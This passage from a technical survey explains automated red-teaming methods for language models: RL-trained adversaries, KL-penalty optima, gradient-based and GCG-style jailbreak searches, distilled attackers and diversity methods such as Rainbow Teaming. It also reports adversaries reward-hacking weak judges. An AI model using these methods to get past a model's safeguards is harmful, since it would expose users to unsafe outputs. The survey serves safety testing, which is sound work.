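The zero-shot questions that caused failures already included a cluster about acting without consequences, and some of those mentioned invisibility. Reinforcement learning led to repeated questions about this weakness, which random sampling had already exposed. The 42.3% failure rate therefore mostly measures how often the chatbot failed on one kind of question. It is also the figure most exposed to reward hacking, because the same classifier supplied the reward and counted the failures.

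The comparison with people also has limits. The human adversaries had been talking to other chatbots and couldn't adapt to this one, while the trained adversary had adapted only to this one. People and programs also found different failures. More than a third of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most a fifth of the adversary's. Of the 100 noun phrases that Perez and colleagues found most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. Some failures had a traceable cause. For example, one offensive joke that the chatbot repeated occurred 546 times in Gopher's training data.

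A smaller adversary, with 7 billion parameters, matched the rate of the human-written questions without reinforcement learning. It reached 13.4% using only the few-shot method with a stronger preference for questions that had worked. Its questions were more varied than the human ones, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, but 36.1% of them were offensive. Reinforcement learning could reach far higher rates, but with much less varied questions.

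Perez and colleagues looked for other failures by changing the instruction and the judge, without reinforcement learning. They found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When they had the adversary ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Some were real helpline numbers given in the wrong context. In longer conversations, an offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely.

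*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the main experiment with small public models, using GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) as the adversary and BlenderBot as the target. The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on how the adversary had first been fine-tuned. Starting from an adversary fine-tuned on failing zero-shot questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies only from 3.7% to 4.2%. Starting from one fine-tuned on failing few-shot questions, it raised the share from 42.1% to 68.9%. But 83% of the resulting lines contained the same sexual word, and such words were already common in the few-shot questions.

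These chatbots are long out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The trade-off between success and variety still applies because it comes from the objective.

### Why reward alone narrows the search

Korbak and colleagues argue that poor exploration and a flawed judge can make the narrowing worse, but that neither is the root cause. Even with perfect exploration and a perfect judge, the adversary earns the highest average reward by repeating the one prompt that causes the worst failure.

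Suppose the judge only passes or fails outputs, and a thousand prompts make the generator fail every time. An adversary that repeats one of them earns the same reward as an adversary that uses all thousand. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the REINFORCE objective favors neither adversary, so it does nothing to protect variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that maximizing expected return causes the loss of variety.

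 That paper locates the pressure to collapse in the expected-reward objective itself, so a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the penalty, there is a single best distribution of prompts, and a short calculation finds it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps for language models in general. In the notation used for adversaries, the problem is to choose probabilities p(x) that maximise

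$$\sum_x p(x)\,\bar{s}(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_x p(x) = 1$$

where s̄(x) is again the prompt's expected score. To enforce the constraint, add λ(Σp(x) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Then differentiate with respect to the probability of one prompt and set the result to zero:

$$\bar{s}(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

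Rearranging gives

$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \frac{\bar{s}(x)}{\beta} + c$$

where c is the same for every prompt. Exponentiating both sides, and choosing c so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\bar{s}(x)/\beta\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\,\exp\!\big(\bar{s}(x')/\beta\big)$$

This is the earlier formula, with exp(s̄(x)/β) as the multiplier on each reference probability and the normalising constant Z written out.

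To confirm that this is the maximum, substitute p* back into the objective. For any distribution p, the objective equals

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p^*\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other distribution can do as well as p*. Dymetman uses this identity to describe training as trying to match p* rather than pursuing reward with a penalty. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula in Bayesian terms, with the reference distribution as the prior, the exponentiated score as the evidence and p* as the posterior.

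The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists were using it by the 2000s, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Perez and colleagues chose their few-shot examples using a rule of the same form, with 0.1 in place of β.

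### The three kinds of prompt again

In the earlier example, the target model fails on 0.1% of common prompts, 2% of less common prompts and 40% of rare ones. If the reference distribution is the mix that users send, and the expected score equals the failure rate, the best possible adversary divides its samples like this:

| Kind of prompt | Reference share | Multiplier, β = 0.1 | Share, β = 0.1 | Multiplier, β = 0.05 | Share, β = 0.05 |
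|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 1.01 | 58% | 1.02 | 3% |
| Less common | 9% | 1.22 | 7% | 1.49 | 0.4% |
| Rare | 1% | 55 | 35% | 2,981 | 97% |

For the rare kind at β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which turns 0.01 into 0.546. The other two kinds come to 0.909 and 0.110. The total, Z, is 1.565, so the rare kind's share is about 35%. Halving β squares every multiplier, so the rare kind's multiplier rises to almost 3,000 and its share to about 97%.

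The share of the less common kind of prompt falls from 9% to 7% and then to 0.4%, even though the target fails on it 20 times as often as on common prompts. A developer can't fix this by tuning the penalty, because no value of β raises the share above about 9.3%. Prompts that reveal a moderate fault lose share to prompts that reveal a severe one, which is one reason for methods that reward variety directly.

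Within each kind, however, the optimum preserves the reference distribution's variety. If two rare prompts have the same expected score and one is twice as likely as the other under the reference distribution, it is also twice as likely under the optimum, whatever the value of β.

Real training can be as sensitive to the penalty as this example is. Perez and colleagues' α corresponds to a penalty weight of α/(1 − α) relative to the reward. Lowering that weight from 0.67 to 0.43 tripled the rate of offensive replies and cut the share of unique three-word sequences from 60.5% to 23.3%. (Their reward has a different scale, so these weights are not comparable with the β values in the table.)

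Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β, because β has no clear meaning by itself. If each prompt either always succeeds or never does, and a share A of reference prompts succeed, then the optimum reaches a success rate μ when

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}$$

For 90% of the adversary's prompts to succeed, β has to be about 0.23 if one in ten reference prompts succeeds, 0.11 if one in a thousand does, and 0.06 if one in a million does. In theory, then, modestly lowering β is enough to make one-in-a-million prompts most of what the adversary writes.

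In practice, the adversary has to write such a prompt before it can learn from one. If it sampled from the reference distribution in batches of 16 prompts, it would need 62,500 batches on average to find one. A graded score can shorten the search by rewarding near misses, but a pass-or-fail judge scores them the same as any other failure.

### Why real adversaries still collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option a non-zero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the conclusion is too strong for an adversary, because a non-zero probability can still be very small. In the example with β at 0.05, a tester who drew 1,000 prompts would see only about four of the less common kind.

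A trained model may also end up far from the optimum. Dymetman demonstrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string succeeds if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings succeed. But the model's only input for each new symbol is the previous one, so it writes the last symbol without access to the first.

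Such a model can succeed most easily by repeating itself. The trained model put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol when β was 0.2, and 97% on one string when β was 0.1. The reference model restricted to successful strings would give about half of its probability to the six strings that the trained model almost never produced. Other settings of the same small model came much closer to the ideal, so its limited view wasn't the whole problem. A model that could represent the ideal exactly also collapsed when the penalty was weak enough.

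Language models are much more capable than this one, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The argument does fit the "invisible" result. A language model can learn to repeat one successful pattern far more easily than to sample every successful question in the right proportion.

### One adversary for many goals

Perez and colleagues trained their adversary for a single criterion and already had a classifier for it. A developer who wants to test for a new failure may have neither a classifier nor the time to train another adversary. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, four researchers at NVIDIA try to train one adversary that works from a written description of any goal.

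The adversary was Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. The researchers took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for known weaknesses. The 15 training goals were mostly kinds of abusive or sexual text, such as insults, threats and slurs, but a few were of other kinds, such as product keys for Windows 10. The goals held back from training were more technical and included writing malware, emitting control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and importing software packages that don't exist.

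For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising a request and, for the training goals, five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Combinations of goals, examples and disguises gave 36,220 training instructions. The adversary wrote five attacks for each instruction, and GRPO compared their rewards. A successful attack earned 1, an unsuccessful one 0 and a badly formatted one −0.2. Across three target models, using the target itself as the judge generally worked better than using a fixed judge.

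They measured success against two target models and chose the version of the adversary that did best on the training goals. They then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, which was given equally detailed instructions.

| Goals | Before training | After training | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals, new instructions | 33.9% | 85% | A larger model with the five questions |
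| Unseen goals | 20.9% | 29.4% | Programs from garak |

The gain on unseen goals was 8.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the gain on training goals. Different judges scored the two rows, so some of the gap may come from the judging. Another version of the adversary reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, but a developer could only have known to choose it after seeing results on those goals, so 29.4% is the better estimate of what to expect on a new goal.

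The adversary also showed direct signs of overfitting. It did best on the training goals after three passes over the training instructions, but its success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. The researchers suspect it was already overfitting to the training goals after one pass.

Training on many goals seemed to reduce reward hacking. The researchers first trained the adversary on one goal at a time, with a garak program as the judge. The program for the malware goal checked only whether a reply contained code, so the adversary learned to make vague requests for a script, which succeeded even when the reply was ordinary code. The adversary also sometimes copied the example in its instructions. The researchers saw few signs of such behavior in the version trained on many goals, which they attribute to the varied instructions and judging questions. The instructions probably also contributed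 more to the variety of attacks than the KL penalty, which had a weight of only 0.001. Even so, the trained adversary's successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

The results on unseen goals depend heavily on garak's programs, which can miss successful attacks and count failed ones. The malware program missed code in some languages, and it counted some replies in which the target refused the request but supplied related code. On some goals, both the trained and untrained adversaries scored zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the program was checking. No person judged the attacks, and every figure comes from a single training run, so the 8.5-point gain has no error bar. A large developer could afford to repeat the run, since one pass over the training instructions took about 15 hours on two machines with eight H100 processors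 each.

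## Learning from inside the target: gradients and distilled searches

A developer who has the target model's weights can compute gradients as well as score its outputs. Suppose a prompt has six tokens, and a table holds a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens at each position. One backward pass through the model gives a derivative for each of the 300,000 entries, while reinforcement learning gets a single number from the same prompt.

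Real prompts consist of whole tokens, which is an obstacle for gradient methods. A search can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't make it 1% more like "dog", so the score has no derivative with respect to the choice of word. Gradient methods therefore need a stand-in for that choice that can change by small amounts.

### Turning a word choice into a mixture

The usual stand-in is the Gumbel-softmax. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed it for training networks that have to make discrete choices. It starts from an exact way of drawing a word at random. If word i has probability π_i, draw a noise value g_i = −log(−log u_i) for each word, where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Add g_i to log π_i and pick the word with the largest total. This procedure selects every word with exactly the right probability, but "pick the largest" has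 no useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a set of weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\!\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The weights add up to one, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. A language model first converts each token into a vector, so it can process the mixture as a weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

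Take a vocabulary of three words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and suppose the noise values are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3.

| Word | Probability | log π + g | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50% | −0.49 | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| blue | 30% | −0.20 | 43.6% | 94.7% |
| green | 20% | −1.91 | 18.6% | 0.000004% |

The noise favours "blue" on this draw. At the low temperature, the model receives something very close to the word "blue", while at the high temperature it receives a blend that corresponds to no word.

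The drawback of the low temperature is that most draws give almost no gradient, while an occasional near-tie between two words gives a huge one. If log π_i rises slightly, the weight y_i rises by y_i(1 − y_i)/τ times as much. For "green" that factor is about 0.08 at the high temperature and 0.0000004 at the low one, so at the low temperature the search learns practically nothing about whether "green" would have been a better choice. When two words are almost tied, the factor can reach 2.5 at the low temperature, against at most 0.125 at the high one. This is how *Learning Discrete Weights Using the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2017) can report that gradients vanish at low temperatures while Jang and colleagues report that they vary too much.

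Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, stopping above zero. They found that many schedules worked, but *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which describes a system that learns to write programs, found that lowering the temperature too fast severely degraded training. In a "straight-through" variant, the model reads a whole word but the derivatives come from the mixture.

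The Gumbel-softmax did better than REINFORCE, which learns from scores, in one of Jang and colleagues' tests. A small network had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, and the loss was 59.0 with the Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with REINFORCE. However, REINFORCE's gradient estimate, though noisy, is correct on average for the real, discrete problem, while the Gumbel-softmax gradient is correct only for mixtures, which a user can't type.

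### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) relaxed input words in this way to search for inputs that would make a model's output break a length limit. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) used the technique to search for prompts that elicit unsafe replies from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. A LaMDA model also served as the safety classifier. ATM and SAGE use gradients to search for failures of image models.

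Each search starts with six prompt positions and equal probabilities for every token. Call the table of adjustable values z. A Gumbel-softmax draw, G, turns z into a soft prompt, x̃ = G(z). The target reads x̃ and predicts the first token of its reply, and another draw turns that prediction into a soft token, which goes back into the target so that it can predict the next one. After four tokens there is a soft reply, ỹ. The classifier reads both and returns p_safe, the probability that the reply is safe. Every step is now smooth, so the derivative of p_safe can pass back through the classifier and the target to z:

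$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{safe}}}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial p_{\text{safe}}}{\partial \tilde{x}} + \frac{\partial p_{\text{safe}}}{\partial \tilde{y}}\,\frac{\partial \tilde{y}}{\partial \tilde{x}}\right)\frac{\partial \tilde{x}}{\partial z}$$

The search adjusts z to reduce p_safe while keeping the weights of both models fixed. It then forms the final prompt from the most probable token at each position.

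The two terms in the brackets correspond to different ways of lowering the safety score. The right-hand one lowers it by making the target's reply worse. The left-hand one bypasses the target, because the classifier also takes the prompt as input, so a prompt full of abuse can lower the score even if the reply is harmless. Wichers and colleagues saw this happen and tried a version that prevents it by always giving the classifier "Hi" in place of the prompt.

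In another version they added a term to keep the prompts readable:

$$\mathcal{L} = p_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t \sum_v \sigma(z_t)_v \,\log p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})$$

Here σ(z_t)_v is the probability of token v at position t, and p_LM is a pretrained language model's prediction from the preceding tokens. The term is small when the prompt favours tokens that are likely under the language model. Its weight, λ, rose from 0 to 1.9 during the search. The term resembles the KL penalty without the part that rewards spreading probability out. Each search only has to produce one prompt, so getting varied prompts requires rerunning the search with new random seeds.

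They also used gradients to fine-tune a language model that writes the prompts. For comparison, they trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, following Perez and colleagues. Each method produced 200 prompts, and the table gives the share that were both distinct and successful. The figures in the middle two columns come from an independent LaMDA classifier with 8 billion parameters. Two of the researchers rated 50 prompts per method for coherence, from 1 to 5.

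| Method | Training classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, reply only | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | 71% | 33% | 12% | 1.73 |
| With readability term | 94% | 86% | 62% | 2.29 |
| Classifier can't see the prompt | 24% | 42% | 57% | 1.35 |
| Prompt writer trained by gradients | 22% | 20% | 19% | 2.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% | 5.00 |

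The plain search mostly found replies that its judge wrongly marked as unsafe. Its success rate fell from 71% to 12% when an independent classifier scored the reply alone, and some of the "unsafe" replies were only stray character codes from web pages. Gradients make this kind of exploitation easier because they show directly which changes lower the classifier's score.

The classifier, which had learned mainly from English, also sometimes rated harmless German replies as unsafe. Half of the prompts from the readability version and all of those from the gradient-trained prompt writer were in German. Wichers and colleagues translated the replies into English before the final count. For the readability version, they also removed German tokens from the vocabulary, which raised its reply-only result from 44% to the 62% in the table. The plain search kept its German tokens, so the fairer comparison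 is 44% for the readability version against 12% for the plain search.

Wichers and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint made the search more successful because it made the prompts more varied, and the count includes only distinct prompts. The prompts were still not very readable, with repeated words and words run together. They also scored 4.13 out of 5 for toxicity. Replying offensively to a string of slurs is a fault in the target, but it would surprise few developers.

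The reinforcement-learning adversary wrote perfectly coherent prompts with the lowest possible toxicity rating. Many of them asked the target to name an offensive word, and the target often did. This is a more useful discovery than the table suggests, but the adversary kept repeating it. When the researchers drew 400 prompts from it instead of 200, the number of distinct successes rose only from 22 to 24. Its 12% therefore mainly reflects repetition. The gradient methods also had more tuning, with roughly 500 to 1,000 trials each, compared with 40 combinations of settings for reinforcement learning.

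Wichers and colleagues then attacked a version of LaMDA that they had trained to be safer. By the reply-only count, the plain gradient search succeeded with 20% of its prompts and reinforcement learning with none. I would not put much weight on the 20%, because the researchers counted triple brackets, an antisemitic marker, as unsafe even when the target was closing brackets that the prompt had opened. The reply began with closing brackets in four of ten randomly chosen examples.

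The most durable result is probably that the two approaches found very different prompts, which is why Wichers and colleagues recommend using both.

### What the gradient costs

A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so they must stay in memory for the classifier, the target and every token of the reply. Wichers and colleagues used six prompt tokens and four reply tokens in most of their tests. A search that scores only four reply tokens can easily miss a fault that only appears in the reply's second paragraph. Length mattered even at this small scale. In the version that hides the prompt from the classifier, increasing the lengths to nine prompt tokens and six reply tokens raised the reply-only result from 57% to 85%.

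The judge must be differentiable too. Neither a program that looks for identity numbers nor a person can give the search a gradient. Even a neural classifier must accept mixtures of the target's tokens as input, which is awkward if it uses a different tokenizer. Using LaMDA as both target and judge avoided that problem, but the judge may then share the target's blind spots. More recent adversaries, such as the one in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, often work without a differentiable judge.

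Converting the mixture back to words can also introduce errors. Suppose the only two-word prompts that work are "ice cream" and "hot dog". The search might end with "ice" at 55% and "hot" at 45% in the first position, and "dog" at 60% and "cream" at 40% in the second. This mixture contains much of both phrases and may score well, but taking the most probable word at each position gives "ice dog". *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) reported that when two networks trained to communicate with relaxed symbols had to use discrete ones, their success rate fell by up to 20%. Wichers and colleagues reduced the mismatch by switching from mixtures to whole tokens partway through some searches. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still describes gradient attacks on language models as brittle because of this conversion.

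Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-guided search for jailbreaks, avoids the loss by using gradients only to suggest replacement tokens. It then tests those replacements as real text and keeps the best. This testing is slow. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for red-teaming methods, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt on an A100 processor for a target with 7 billion parameters. The results also tend to be unreadable, and the search has to start again for each new prompt.

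### Searching slowly, then training a fast adversary

In distillation, a developer uses good prompts found by a slow search to train a model that writes such prompts directly. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the same distinction between "prompt-level" methods, which search for individual prompts, and "generator-level" methods, which train a model to produce them.

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, alternate between searching and training. The adversary receives a request, r, and learns to write an addition to it, q. In the search phase, the program builds an addition one token at a time. The adversary suggests the next tokens, the target model's probabilities show which suggestions work best, and the program keeps the most promising versions. In the training phase, the adversary learns to imitate the additions that the search found:

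$$q^* \approx \arg\min_q \big[L(r,q) - \lambda \log p_\theta(q \mid r)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\max_\theta \sum_r \log p_\theta(q^* \mid r)$$

L is low when the addition reads naturally and the target is likely to give the intended reply. The other term in the search favours additions that the adversary is already likely to write, so that each training example is only a small step beyond what it can do. The adversary trains on the best additions found so far, which are stored in a replay buffer. As it improves, it suggests better tokens for the next search, and the cycle repeats.

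*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same loop to image models. The target generates an image for each candidate, and the candidate is scored on its readability and on how closely the image matches the content the search is looking for. The search needs only the images, not the target's weights. *When Search Goes Wrong* (2025) takes a simpler approach to testing language models that search the web. It refines a set of test queries by repeated search and then fine-tunes a model on them, because repeating this refinement for every query would be too slow and expensive.

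The speed gains are large once training is over. Paulus and colleagues report one to two seconds per prompt, against 20 minutes to several hours for earlier searches, and put the gain at about 800 times. That figure leaves out training, which took about 16 hours on two A100s for targets with 7 billion parameters. With training included, and HarmBench's 20 minutes as the cost of a slow search, the comparison looks like this:

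| Prompts needed | Slow search, processor-hours | Distilled adversary, processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 32 |
| 100 | 33 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 88 |

The distilled adversary breaks even at roughly 100 prompts, and its advantage approaches the claimed figure only when a developer wants hundreds of thousands of prompts. The table overstates distillation's advantage because it counts prompts rather than successes, and a prompt from a search devoted to one request was more likely to work on the first try.

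Liu and colleagues' timings, averaged over four image models, show the same pattern. Their trained adversary produced its test prompts in 41 seconds, while three methods that search separately for each prompt took 27.5, 33 and 76.5 hours. Training took 13.5 hours, so the whole process was two to six times as fast. An adversary trained for one kind of content did poorly on others, so the developer would have to train again for each new criterion.

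Paulus and colleagues go further and conclude from their results that gradients through the target are not essential for finding adversarial prompts. They argue that a gradient describes only tiny changes, whereas replacing a token is a large jump, and that requiring readable text already rules out most of the jumps a gradient might suggest. If that is right, the main benefit of having the weights may be easy access to the target's probabilities, which their search does use. They also tried training an adversary by reinforcement learning and got unsatisfactory results, but more recent adversaries trained that way suggest that the problem was the setup rather than the method.

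As in reinforcement learning, the adversary must still find a failure before it can learn from it, because the search chooses only among tokens the adversary proposes. Further rounds of training may just help the adversary find the failures it has already found faster and more reliably.

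## Keeping the finds varied and realistic

An adversary can raise its success rate without finding any new failure, so a developer also has to look at three properties of the prompts it finds. Variety is how much their wording differs. Coverage is how many different causes of failure they expose. Realism is how likely users are to send prompts like them.

Raising one of these can lower another. Suppose an image model garbles lettering in three unrelated ways: it drops letters from long words, leaves out accents, and distorts letters on curved surfaces. Three adversaries each return 60 prompts that make it fail.

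| Collection | Variety | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: differently worded requests for long words on signs, banners and cakes | High | One cause | High |
| B: requests that all follow one sentence pattern, 20 for each cause | Low | Three causes | High |
| C: strings of loosely connected words, 20 for each cause | High | Three causes | Low |

Sets B and C both have more coverage than set A. B is less varied than A, while C is more varied than B but less realistic than either A or B. A developer repairing the model should choose B, because every prompt in A leads to the same repair, but A would score higher than B on the measures that most papers report.

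### What the usual measures count

Most studies measure variety with Self-BLEU, embedding similarity or both. Self-BLEU measures how many of each prompt's word sequences also occur in the other prompts, averaged over sequences of several lengths and over all the prompts.

Counting shared two-word sequences can be misleading about whether two prompts test the same weakness. The prompts "a wooden sign reading Congratulations" and "a wooden sign reading Crème" share three of their four two-word sequences, an overlap of 75%, so they count as near-duplicates even though the first tests long words and the second tests accents. "My daughter's graduation banner, with Congratulations painted across it" tests the same long word as the first prompt but shares no two-word sequence with it, so those two count as unrelated.

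Embedding similarity compares meanings instead. An encoder, which is a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, turns each prompt x into a vector φ(x). The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and their distance is 1 minus the similarity:

$$\text{sim}(x,x') = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

This would probably reveal that the sign and the banner are related. But an encoder has no access to the reasons the target model fails, and an average over pairs can hide how few ideas a collection contains. Suppose 100 prompts form two groups of 50, with a distance of 1 between the groups and 0 within them. Their average distance is 0.51. If another 100 prompts form ten groups of 10, with a distance of 0.5 between groups and 0 within them, their average is 0.45, so the collection with two ideas scores higher than the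 one with ten.

Prompt length also affects the score. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that the average distance between pairs of prompts from an untrained adversary was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third and about 0.20 among the longest. An adversary that starts writing longer prompts can therefore seem to lose variety without changing its approach. Length can also raise the score. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* found that its adversary could look more varied simply by adding arbitrary text, and so penalized long prompts.

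Coverage has no standard measure because nobody knows all the causes of failure in advance. Researchers instead count proxies such as topics, styles of attack or clusters of similar prompts.

### Rewarding novelty

Neither the judge's score nor the KL penalty rewards an adversary for trying something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add a bonus for prompts unlike those the adversary has already written. In the notation used so far, their objective is

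$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[s(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} - \lambda_E\log p_\theta(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\Big]$$

The two B terms are the novelty bonuses. The first is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU score against every earlier prompt in the training run, and the second is the negative of the sum of its embedding similarities to them. Both fall when the adversary repeats itself. Suppose two unrelated prompts score 0.9 and 0.7, only the second bonus applies, and its weight is 0.01. After the adversary has written the first prompt 21 times, another copy gets 0.9 − 0.21 = 0.69, which is less than the 0.7 for the second prompt.

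The λ_E term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the adversary for spreading its probability widely. It has a cost in realism. Without the novelty terms, the best possible adversary becomes

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{s}(x)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right)$$

If β and λ_E are equal, the exponent on the reference probability is one half. So if two prompts have the same expected score and one is 10,000 times less likely than the other under the reference distribution, the adversary is only 100 times less likely to produce it.

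Hong and colleagues used a small adversary, the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a hate-speech classifier as the judge. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, their adversary succeeded about as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and wrote more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, it also succeeded more often. No KL penalty weight gave the same combination of success and variety. Sampling the adversary's words more randomly increased variety, but much less than the novelty bonuses did.

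Their most striking result is 196 prompts that drew "toxic" replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model that had produced no toxic replies on an existing set of prompts. That count needs checking by hand, because the four examples in the main text look like classifier errors. All four are bland questions with polite, confused replies. In one, the model says the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives a 94% probability of toxicity. A novelty bonus encourages an adversary to explore such errors as thoroughly as real failures.

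Later papers describe problems with novelty bonuses. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that adversaries with explicit rewards for novelty still settle on a few similar prompts or fail to find effective ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) finds that rewarding prompts that differ in meaning from past ones helps at first, but that the benefit fades as training continues.

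### Keeping one prompt per cell

An archive preserves variety by storing it outside the adversary. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, set up a grid with ten kinds of harmful content along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds a single prompt, and the goal is to find the best prompt for every cell z:

$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

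Here d(x) is the cell that prompt x belongs to, and f(x) is how badly the target model does on it. A prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so a very successful prompt in one cell can't displace a weaker one in another.

In each round, the program takes a random prompt from the archive and picks a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target replies to the new prompt, and a judge compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the worse reply. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer such comparisons to numerical scores partly because a score can reach its maximum, after which the search cannot recognise a better prompt.

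This process changes no model's weights, so its progress is stored entirely in the archive, where old prompts serve as starting points for filling new cells. In a separate test, the search looked for trivia questions that the target answered wrongly, using a grid that sorted them by topic, question word and length. It filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the language model wrote every question from scratch.

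After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. These figures cannot be compared with the success rate of an adversary that writes freely, because an archive holds exactly one prompt per cell, including the difficult cells.

Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had filled many cells with slight variations of the same highly effective prompts. A full archive can therefore expose very few causes of failure. The developer also chooses the grid's categories beforehand, so a failure that depends on something else, such as the position of a word in the prompt, has no cell of its own.

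### Choosing goals before attempts

The OpenAI study splits the work in two. First, a language model writes a long and varied list of goals, which is easy because the goals don't have to succeed. Then reinforcement learning trains an adversary to achieve whichever goal it receives. The adversary makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward for an attempt is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{difference}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

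The second factor is high when the adversary's first attempt resembles an example written for that goal, which discourages it from using one prompt for every goal. The third is high when a later attempt differs from the earlier ones. Multiplying the factors stops the adversary from giving up on one aim to do better on another. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

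The difference factor compares each attempt with the most similar earlier attempt rather than with the average, so repeating even one earlier attempt lowers the reward. In one version, the researchers also removed the part of each embedding that lies in the directions of the goals. The remainder mostly reflects style, so the adversary can't earn the reward just by changing the subject.

They trained adversaries about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, and tested them on 654 new goals with ten attempts at each. The figures below are averages over three training runs. Higher values in the last two columns mean more variety.

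| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus, following Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

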